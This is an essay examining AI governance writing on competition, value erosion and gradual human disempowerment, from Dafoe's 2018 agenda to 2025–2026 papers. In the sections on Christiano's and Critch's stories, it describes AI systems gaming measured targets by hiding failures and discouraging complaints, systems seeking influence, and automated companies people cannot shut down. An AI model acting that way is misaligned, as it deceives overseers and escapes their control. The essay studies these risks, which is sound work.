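The human-run economy never gets poorer. After 50 years it produces more than 11 times as much as at the start, and its people still make their own decisions. Bostrom distinguishes this kind of defeat, in which a way of life survives in full strength while its share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking, from one in which it runs out of resources and dies out. He would call the shrinking share a disaster too, because the resources the automated economy takes could have supported more worthwhile lives. He also doubts that the smaller group could protect its property forever.

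Someone who cares only about the people in the human-run economy may find this much less alarming. They have what they wanted, and they are rich. How worried they should be depends on several assumptions in the example:

- **Growth decides influence.** A small economy might still defend itself well, for example with nuclear weapons, or its larger neighbor might leave it alone.
- **The gap persists.** If the automated economy's advantage disappeared after ten years, because it had automated everything worth automating, the human-run economy would keep its 39 percent. It would also have about 39 percent after 50 years if human involvement cost it only one percentage point of growth a year, so that it grew by 9 percent.
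- **No agreement or regulation intervenes.** The two governments could agree to keep people in certain decisions, and both would then bear the cost.

The example also assumes that keeping people involved slows growth. That may be true of routine decisions, but people might also catch expensive mistakes. On the other hand, voters in the human-run economy could see the same projection and give up their policy in the first decade instead of keeping it for 50 years. Bostrom expects such anticipation to speed up the process, since a power that foresees its decline may abandon its values before a rival overtakes it.

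He discusses taxes as a remedy. If a government charged companies $60 each time they handed a major decision to a machine, a company that saved $100 by doing so would still do it, while one that saved only $40 would leave the decision to a person. The government could spend the revenue on the activities it wanted to preserve. This would be cheaper than a ban, because machines would still make the decisions where they save the most.

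But if only the human-run economy imposed the tax, it would still grow more slowly than its rival, and the table would hardly change. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could control this sort of evolution, a term he uses broadly to include a stable alliance of leading powers or a moral code that everyone enforces. He warns that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. In the agenda, Dafoe is more hopeful about ordinary institutions, writing that the right ones could greatly reduce, and plausibly eliminate, all four of his catastrophic risks.

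### From safety to anything of value

Dafoe explained the idea more fully in a 2020 essay on the field of AI governance. He began with the race in which developers give up safety for speed, and argued that the same pressure applies to any value that trades off against performance. He suggested that examples from the world economy might include privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. He thought that in the long run, competition could lead to the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values.

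In his 2022 handbook chapter, Dafoe also mentioned sustainability and decentralized technological development. He explicitly called the race on safety a structural risk and described value erosion as its general form, a connection he had not drawn in 2018. The agenda describes actors facing a choice, such as the newspaper owners. The later works add selection, in which the actors that make the sacrifice spread and the others dwindle. Selection can therefore make a value rarer even if nobody who holds it gives it up.

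Dafoe illustrates the pressure with Facebook head Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for an appearance before Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies. A country might then accept a monopoly at home to avoid falling behind abroad. The example shows how people can use foreign competition to argue against a domestic value. It is weak evidence that the trade-off was real, because Facebook had an interest in claiming it was.

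Dafoe also responds to the objection that competition may not erode what people care about, since human life has improved over the long term despite constant military and economic competition. He replies that earlier technological revolutions, such as the start of farming, did not clearly make people better off, and that the gains of the past two centuries may last only as long as employers and governments need people.

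This answer is reasonable, but it makes value erosion depend on a forecast about work. If AI continues to make most workers more productive, competition will give governments and companies a reason to treat them well. Two centuries of improvement are some evidence about a world in which people remain useful, but little evidence about one in which they don't.

Dafoe thinks the slow pace of value erosion may make it easier to observe and manage than a sudden catastrophe, but may also keep it from attracting enough attention before the new values become entrenched.

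### Whether competition rewards safety

A reader of the 2020 essay objected in the comments that competition often makes products safer. Parents pay more for safe baby products, and carmakers advertise their safety records. When companies leave out a safety feature, it may be because customers don't think it is worth the price. Another commenter replied that carmakers had taken decades to include seat belts as standard. The first reader cited an account of Ford trying to sell them as a $27 option, which only 2 percent of its buyers chose.

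On this view, competition causes too little safety only if there is an externality. If a dangerous AI system threatened only its developer and the developer's customers, they would weigh the danger themselves, and AI safety would not be a big problem. The commenter also disputed Dafoe's examples, arguing that governments had done much of the damage to privacy without strong competitive pressure, and that consumers had willingly given up privacy for better or cheaper services.

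Dafoe agreed that competition will encourage safety where safety helps a company win. He was concerned about the safety that does not improve performance. Suppose an AI company has 20 engineers who stop its product from deleting customers' files and 20 who study dangers that no customer will ever notice. If a rival catches up, the company has good reason to keep the first team and move the second to product development.

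This pressure is stronger the more that extra effort improves the chance of winning. If spending another $1 million raises a company's chance from 50 to 60 percent, the company will find it hard to spend the money on anything else. If luck mostly decides the winner, or one company is far ahead, the same money makes little difference and the pressure is weak.

Dafoe's main reply was that a race itself creates an externality. Whatever raises one competitor's chance of winning lowers the other's, so both invest more in winning than would be best for them together. He argued that this can happen even if each competitor puts only itself at risk.

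A standard model of contests supports him. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth $100 million, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If each spends $5 million, each has a 50 percent chance and an expected profit of $45 million. But a company that raised its spending to $17 million would have a 77 percent chance and an expected profit of about $60 million. Both therefore spend more, until each has spent $25 million and neither can gain by changing its spending alone. Each still has a 50 percent chance, but its expected profit has fallen to $25 million. Together they have spent half the value of the prize, without harming any outsider.

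Competitors could also spend by taking risks, working long hours or neglecting their principles. In 2022, Dafoe applied a related model, the all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder wins. Under typical assumptions, each of two bidders pays on average a third of what the prize is worth to them. He concluded that a leader who saw existential stakes in winning an AI race might rationally accept a 33 percent chance of nuclear war. That figure depends heavily on the model, and the risk is not purely private, since a nuclear war would also kill people outside the race.

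### How far the reply succeeds

Dafoe's reply refutes the claim that competition is harmless if it endangers only the competitors, but not the broader claim that the harm requires an externality, because he answers by pointing to one. The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests, since the agenda had already described all four catastrophic risks as negative externalities.

The reply works best if the prize is fixed. In the contest model, the companies' extra spending only changes who wins, but in an ordinary market, extra spending may also create something useful. Two restaurant owners who work 80 hours a week to win each other's customers may both wish they could agree to work 50, but their customers get better meals. The owners lose something they value, but society may still gain. Military superiority is much closer to a fixed prize, since one state can have it only if its rivals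 don't. The race to build AI is a mix of both, because the same effort can produce better medicines and a strategic advantage.

Dafoe's narrower definition of safety also makes part of his claim true by definition. If "safety" means only the precautions that do not help a company win, competition gives companies no reason to take them. The substantive claim is that these precautions shrink as a race becomes closer. The contest model makes this plausible, but confirming it would require measurements from real companies.

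He did not defend his examples in the reply, though he used privacy and relative equality again in the 2022 chapter. The objection to the privacy example is still a good one. If people accept less privacy because they prefer free services, they have chosen that trade, and competition has not forced it on them.

Bostrom had a stronger answer to this part of the objection. He gave three reasons why a free market might fail to preserve worthwhile lives even if some people valued them enough to pay for them. First, more productive rivals might take those people's property, by force or by influencing governments. Second, those people's descendants might come to want different things. Third, the survival of such lives may be a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it whether or not they pay. If a million people would each give $100 to preserve something, it is worth $100 million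 to them. But each person's gift makes almost no difference, so each may keep the money and the thing may disappear.

The last of these reasons suggests a way to distinguish value erosion from a change in what people want. Someone who never cared about privacy will neither pay for it nor vote for a law that protects it. Someone who cares about it but would lose too much by holding out alone may refuse to pay for it and still support a rule that applies to everybody. We know that 2 percent of buyers chose to pay for seat belts individually, but not how the other 98 percent would have voted on a law requiring belts in every car.

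## How far the early agendas treated competition as a route to loss of human control

Dafoe and his colleagues mostly described how competition could make people lose things they value while still running their own affairs. The newspaper owners who cut back on checking, for example, were under pressure but made every cut themselves. Dafoe and his colleagues also argued clearly that competition could produce machines nobody can control. They came close to arguing that people could lose control of events even while every machine obeyed its operator, but they did not make that argument.

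Three claims about competition are easy to confuse:

- **Unsafe systems:** competition leads developers to build AI systems they cannot control.
- **Value erosion:** competition among controllable systems destroys things people care about.
- **Disempowerment:** competition among controllable systems ends people's influence over the economy, the state or the future.

Suppose a bank rushes to release a trading program before its rival does, and the program doesn't stop when ordered to. In that case, the bank has built an unsafe system. If the program does stop when ordered, but the bank closes its rural branches to match the rival's costs, its owners have given up something they valued. Disempowerment goes further than this. The program still follows orders, but the bank no longer needs staff, small depositors or the goodwill of any town, and a manager who reopened the branches would put it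 out of business.

Each problem needs a different remedy. Better engineering could fix the trading program, and an agreement among banks could save the branches. After disempowerment, the people who want a similar agreement may have nothing left to bargain with.

### Competition and control in the 2018 agenda

When Dafoe connects competition with human control, he is usually writing about unsafe systems. He expects a race to increase the risk from misaligned AI and fears "catastrophic corner-cutting" in hurried projects. He adds that great caution before deploying a powerful system, which a race discourages, may be close to both necessary and sufficient for safety.

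Dafoe also warns that AI could let a crisis between great powers escalate faster than humans could manage. In such a flash war, people could lose control of events even if every weapon worked as instructed. This is the agenda's clearest example of rivalry causing a loss of human control while the systems themselves remain controllable. But Dafoe mentions it only as a cause of inadvertent war, in a crisis that might last hours or days. He does not suggest that governments would gradually lose their power in peacetime.

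Dafoe gives value erosion one sentence in the introduction and never uses the term again. He returns to the idea when discussing races, writing that rivals have strong incentives to trade away values "like safety, transparency, accountability, democracy". Accountability and democracy are ways for people to control their governments. If states gave them up one after another to keep pace with rivals, citizens would lose influence even if every AI system followed instructions. The sentence implies something close to disempowerment, but Dafoe moves straight on to safety.

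His research questions on races follow the same priority. He asks whether a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, whether a team could keep its lead by closing off its research, which states might form alliances, and what kind of event could start a race. He also asks how much risk a race adds, given the trade-off between safety and performance. Although he lists the loss of values to competition as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, he does not ask which values besides safety would be lost, how quickly, or whether people could recover them. His closest question, in the chapters on economics, is whether countries could escape a tax-cutting contest by negotiating a global tax system.

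An analogy in the chapter on AI safety comes closer to the later idea of disempowerment. Dafoe compares controlling powerful AI to "the problem of alignment in capitalism", meaning how to write laws that make profit-seeking companies produce social value. His examples of failure include Enron's accounting, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Volkswagen's deception of emissions regulators. These companies did great harm even though they employed people with common sense and their regulators were about as intelligent as they were. Dafoe concludes that AI systems, which may lack common sense and be much more intelligent than their regulators, could be even harder to control.

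The analogy also suggests that if a company can harm the public while sensible people work there, it might do so more easily once it has replaced them with obedient machines, which would not resign or call a journalist. Dafoe does not draw this conclusion in 2018.

Dafoe generally assumes that the public will remain powerful. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade Americans that it was not a significant development, but public alarm still changed American technology policy within months. Dafoe uses this case to argue that public opinion can move governments against their wishes, and he worries that it could lead to "overly reactive" regulation of AI. In a footnote, he suggests that AI could displace enough workers to cause a political and economic crisis on the scale of the Great Depression. In both cases he worries about how people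 might use their influence and does not consider that they might lose it.

He wants institutions to be "resilient to drift and hijacking", but the two dangers he describes are totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority. In both, some people rule over others, and he does not describe a society in which hardly anyone rules.

### Machine speed

Zwetsloot and Dafoe come closest to discussing competition as a route to loss of human control when they quote Bob Work, who thought adversaries "operating at machine speed" might force the United States to adopt autonomous weapons.

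The pressure Work describes could lead governments to hand over decisions gradually. In his example, no government wants to leave the decision to a machine, but each might do so to avoid losing to one that has. The same could happen with intelligence reports, supply lines and budgets, until officials had little left to decide. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not extend the reasoning this far. They quote Work to support their claim about unsafe systems, that states might accept a known risk of accidents in return for speed, and they conclude that safety is a political challenge as well as a technical one.

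Elsewhere, they describe AI as putting pressure on decision-makers, "even well-intentioned and competent ones". In their main examples, people still make the decisions, as when an engineer turns off a brake or a government escalates a crisis, and the harm comes from choosing badly under pressure. Disempowerment, by contrast, would mean that people no longer made the important choices, or that their choices no longer had much effect.

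### Digital voters and AI services

Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn discuss this route to loss of control more fully in their policy paper. They argue that a race would make developers less willing to wait while they install and test ways of controlling AI, and that developers would avoid control methods that need a lot of extra computing power. If one such method made a system 20 percent slower, for example, it might be the first thing a developer dropped when a rival caught up.

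They also claim that competition could erode values. If digital minds can suffer, a country that protects them from exploitation may lose business to countries that don't. Citing Bostrom's 2004 paper, they add that evolutionary dynamics could push development in bad directions, and that only global coordination could prevent this.

Bostrom and colleagues come closest to describing disempowerment when they discuss elections. If a country with 100 million human voters also gave the vote to a million digital minds, and these doubled in number every month by copying themselves, there would be 128 million of them after seven months, enough to outvote all the humans. Copies would probably vote the same way as the original, so anyone who wanted political influence would have a reason to make more. Bostrom and colleagues expect that people would spend wastefully on such "voting surrogates" and that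 those who couldn't afford them or refused to buy them would be politically marginalized.

The surrogates might all vote exactly as their makers intended, so the example combines competition, controllable systems and a loss of influence for most people. But it depends on a mistake that a legislature could avoid. Bostrom and colleagues mention one solution, which is to make a voter share one vote with any copy they create.

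They are also less attached to political participation than later writers. They consider a superintelligent AI that learns what people want and takes account of it without asking them to vote. If voting only made the results worse, they write, wanting to take part might come to seem "quaint and perverse". This arrangement could be good as long as the AI kept serving people, but they do not explain what would keep it doing so once people stopped taking part.

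Eric Drexler, another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, published *Reframing Superintelligence* in January 2019. He argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own long-term goals. It could consist of many services, each doing a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a chip. Dafoe had cited an unfinished version in the agenda as one way of limiting what AI systems can do.

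Drexler was fairly optimistic about human control, arguing that people could keep directing AI research after software had taken over most of the work. They could also ask several separately built systems for advice and compare the answers, which would make it harder for the systems to collude. In this account, competition among systems is partly a safeguard. But he warned that competition for users might favor appealing messages over accurate ones.

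If disempowerment is possible, it could happen in the world Drexler describes, because the services there do what people ask. But his main concerns about that world are that someone might use the services to build a dangerous agent, and that the services would empower malicious people and speed up harmful uses of technology. He does not argue that companies and governments that use obedient services to compete would stop needing people.

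### Stories of a slow handover

In March 2019, a month after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, Paul Christiano of OpenAI published a blog post called *What Failure Looks Like*. The first of its two stories describes a gradual loss of human influence as people use machine learning to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force, for example, can measure complaints and how safe citizens say they feel. Its software may improve both figures by preventing crime, but later it may improve them more easily by hiding the force's failures and discouraging complaints.

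People notice and correct some of these problems, but the systems become harder to understand, and human reasoning has less and less effect on what happens. Some states try to slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". His second story ends more suddenly, with AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

Christiano therefore described both competition and a gradual end to human influence, but he presented the two stories as what might happen if researchers fail to solve intent alignment. The police software raises the score it was given without doing what the police force meant. It is like the robot that breaks the vase, but it affects a whole society. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also describes the post as showing what misaligned AI could lead to. In the first story,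 the harm starts with uncontrollable systems, and competition mainly makes it harder to stop.

Andrew Critch made competition much more central in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. He discussed "robust agent-agnostic processes", which continue whichever people or machines carry them out, so replacing one person or machine changes little. This idea is very similar to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test.

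In one of his stories, companies automate their managers as well as their workers, because companies with faster management win more business. The automated companies trade more and more with one another. Their human owners grow rich at first and cannot tell whether the companies are still serving people. By the time the owners are sure the companies are not, everyone depends on the companies and nobody can shut them down. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

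It is hard to say whether these companies' systems are controllable. Each pursues the production goals it was given, but presumably no owner intended to run out of drinking water. If the software fully understood and shared its owner's intentions, it would at least have warned the owner. But the warning might not have been enough, because an owner who stopped production would lose business to companies that carried on. The story seems to involve both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination.

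In 2022, Clarke and Whittlestone brought these ideas into the discussion of structural risk. Their examples of AI risks with structural causes include stories in which competent, well-meaning people gradually hand over control to AI because it is the only way to stay competitive. They cite the first part of Christiano's post. In a footnote, they add that the avalanche comparison expresses essentially the same idea as Critch's.

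They conclude that this kind of risk is separate from accidents and misuse because it requires neither incompetence nor malice. But they also call the examples "alignment failure stories", and harm from an AI system that pursues the wrong goal would usually count as an accident. Structural causes explain well why people in these stories hand over control, but explain less well why the systems then use it badly.

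### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest argument that people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. David Krueger, one of its co-authors, had earlier objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People have some explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and think, which gives them a reason to treat people reasonably well. If AI does these things better and more cheaply, that need disappears, and votes and purchases may then have less effect too.

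People's influence over a government can depend on how much it needs them. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion of it from wages. If half the workers stop working in protest, the government loses $40 billion, or 40 percent of its revenue, so it has to listen. After automation, it collects $200 billion, only $10 billion of it from wages. The same protest now costs it $5 billion, or 2.5 percent of its revenue. The government can now ignore the protesters, even though they have the same grievance and the same right to protest.

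People normally use one institution to correct another, for example by voting for laws to restrain companies or using a free press to expose officials. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this becomes harder when the economy, the state and culture all depend less on people at the same time. Companies that earn most of the money can influence both the law and what people read about them.

None of this requires an AI system to want power. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* also emphasizes that people could lose their influence even if researchers prevent AI systems from seeking power or scheming. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from human interests while each system pursues the goals it was given.

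The idea that rulers treat people better when they need them predates the work of Kulveit and colleagues. Dafoe had applied it to soldiers in the agenda and later to workers, and Bostrom and colleagues had written that automated security might let a regime survive without support from the public or wider elites. Kulveit and colleagues extended the idea to culture and explained how losses in one part of society could cause losses in the others.

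*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a simpler version of the process. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. In its example, AI takes over jobs until people can no longer afford basic necessities. It recommends managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. A generous basic income would solve poverty but do much less about the loss of influence, since people would depend on payments from a government that no longer needed them.

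Those payments might cost very little. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, 5 percent of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year. Even a ruling group that cared only slightly about other people might pay that. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would necessarily make people poor or lead to extinction. But the recipients could not make the group keep paying if it changed its mind.

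The texts differ on all three claims:

| Text | Unsafe systems | Value erosion | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe (2018) | Yes, with many research questions | Yes, in one sentence | Only in a fast military crisis |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) | Yes | Partly, in the example of privacy | No |
| Bostrom and colleagues (2020) | Yes | Yes, for the welfare of digital minds | Partly, in the example of digital voters |
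| Drexler (2019) | Yes, but considers it avoidable | Partly, in competition for users | No |
| Christiano (2019) | Yes | Yes, but through misaligned systems | Yes, but through misaligned systems |
| Critch (2021) | Partly | Yes | Yes, though the systems may not be fully controllable |
| Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) | Yes | Partly, in the example of privacy | Yes, but through misaligned systems |
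| Kulveit and colleagues (2025) | Not needed for the argument | Yes | Yes |

### Whether good advice would be enough

If AI systems are controllable, people could use them to protect their influence. Everyone might have an AI adviser that warned them of the danger and told them what to do about it. Dafoe asked in the agenda whether AI could settle disputes, find ways for strangers to cooperate, and help rivals keep their promises through contracts enforced by software. Such contracts would be especially useful to governments, which have no court above them to enforce their promises.

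Christiano made a related argument in another 2019 post, on what he called the "strategy-stealing assumption". If people control 99 percent of the world's resources and have AI as capable as any other, their AI can copy any strategy that somebody else uses to gain influence, so they should be able to keep about 99 percent of the influence. He offered this as an assumption to examine and listed many ways it could fail.

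The argument works best for people who own something. A household whose only asset is its ability to work has nothing for a brilliant adviser to invest. Even wealthy households have living expenses. Suppose a household and an automated company start with equal wealth and both earn 10 percent a year. The company reinvests everything, while the household spends enough that its wealth grows by only 7 percent a year. After 50 years, the household has 29 times its original wealth, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 to 20 percent.

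Advice also can't remove the need for collective action. A worker's adviser might recommend that all workers refuse to train the software that will replace them. If only one worker refuses, that worker loses the job and the company trains the software anyway. The adviser would have to organize most of the workers at once, while a strike could still hurt the company.

Kulveit and colleagues similarly reply that people might notice what was happening, but those who held back would still lose to competitors who didn't, and the institutions people would use to coordinate would already be less responsive to them. Helpful AI might therefore not be enough, but this doesn't mean that coordination would fail, and good advisers would make it considerably easier. Much depends on whether people get such help before or after they lose their bargaining power.

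### Whether owners would still be in control

In most of these scenarios, someone still owns the automated companies and commands the automated armies. If the systems obey them, it seems odd to say that humans have lost control.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about losing control of AI seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system, and they could also lose it without any AI system gaining it.

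Chin and colleagues think control has four requirements. Suppose the voters of a town want to keep its hospital open:

- They have to be able to set the goal and change it later, for example through elections.
- They need a working process for finding out how the hospital is doing, deciding what to do and acting on the decision.
- They need enough power to overcome obstacles, such as the money to match the salaries that other hospitals offer.
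- The officials and contractors who work for them have to pursue the same goal, or at least compatible ones.

The town could fail at any of these even if all its software worked perfectly. For instance, if most tax revenue came from companies that could move elsewhere, the voters could still set the goal but might no longer have the money to achieve it.

Chin and colleagues also argue that control is relative. One group may have it while another has lost it, and a person may have control at one level but not at a higher one. Suppose a factory owner orders an AI manager to keep 200 employees whose work machines could do more cheaply. The manager obeys, but the factory's prices are higher than its rivals', so it loses its customers and closes. The owner kept control of the manager but, because of competition, could not save the jobs.

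The objection is partly right. A monopolist or a dictator without serious rivals could keep control over events, so it would be misleading to say that humanity as a whole had lost it. That danger, which Torges tried to estimate, is better described as concentrated power. But most people would still have lost influence, and owners who faced strong competition might have much less control over events than over their machines.

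Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the potential for loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time, so that potential can't by itself show that AI poses a new danger. Kulveit and colleagues can answer the objection, which some people raise, that humanity never had control to lose, because their argument is about a decline in influence. Voters and workers have never controlled history, but they have had some influence and could end up with much less.

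### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. Jedlička examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and thinks both describe a society that slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

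In these gradual scenarios, each loss of influence makes the next more likely. Jedlička objects that a loss can also provoke a reaction that slows the process. If automation put millions of people out of work, they might organize, elect new leaders and restrict it. Other people would organize against them, and different countries might adopt AI at very different speeds. The expectation of powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before the technology arrived. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity" and expects more possible futures than the gradual scenarios allow.

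The backlash against AI before the 2026 American midterm elections gives this some support, since it showed that people will oppose AI while they still have votes and most still have jobs. The agenda's example of Sputnik also suggests that public opinion can change policy quickly.

Jedlička also charges that the scenarios are technologically deterministic, meaning that they treat technology as developing by its own logic and dictating how society changes. This charge is less convincing. Jedlička prefers the image of an open door, which people can choose not to go through. Kulveit and colleagues, like Dafoe, think competition pushes people through it, so their argument depends on how people and institutions compete as well as on what machines can do. They also propose ways to measure and strengthen human influence, which would make little sense if they thought the outcome was inevitable.

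Both sides could be right about different periods. Resistance is most effective while governments and companies need people, which is also when the danger is hardest to see. In the tax example, a protest that costs the government 40 percent of its revenue might win lasting protections, but the same protest twenty years later might win nothing. History is a limited guide to the later period because workers who protested against earlier machines usually belonged to a society that still needed most people's labor.

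### Reading the 2025 argument into the 2018 agenda

The agenda's sentence on value erosion describes competition that gradually overrides what people want, without a malfunction or a malicious actor. Readers who know the work of Kulveit and colleagues will easily recognize the idea. It might even count as a loss of control under Chin and colleagues' definition, since the competitors have goals they can't achieve.

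That reading goes beyond what Dafoe wrote. His competitors sacrifice their values to gain "more power and wealth", whereas the people Kulveit and colleagues describe lose both, at least relative to the institutions around them. A government that gives up privacy to strengthen its army has suffered value erosion, but it is still in charge and may be stronger than before. The agenda does not explain how that government, or the people it governs, would lose all influence.

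Dafoe's later work comes closer to that conclusion, especially where it ties people's welfare to their usefulness, but it would be misleading to attribute its argument to the 2018 agenda. The agenda contained some parts of that argument, including competition that overrides values and rulers who no longer need soldiers, but Dafoe placed them in different chapters and did not connect them.
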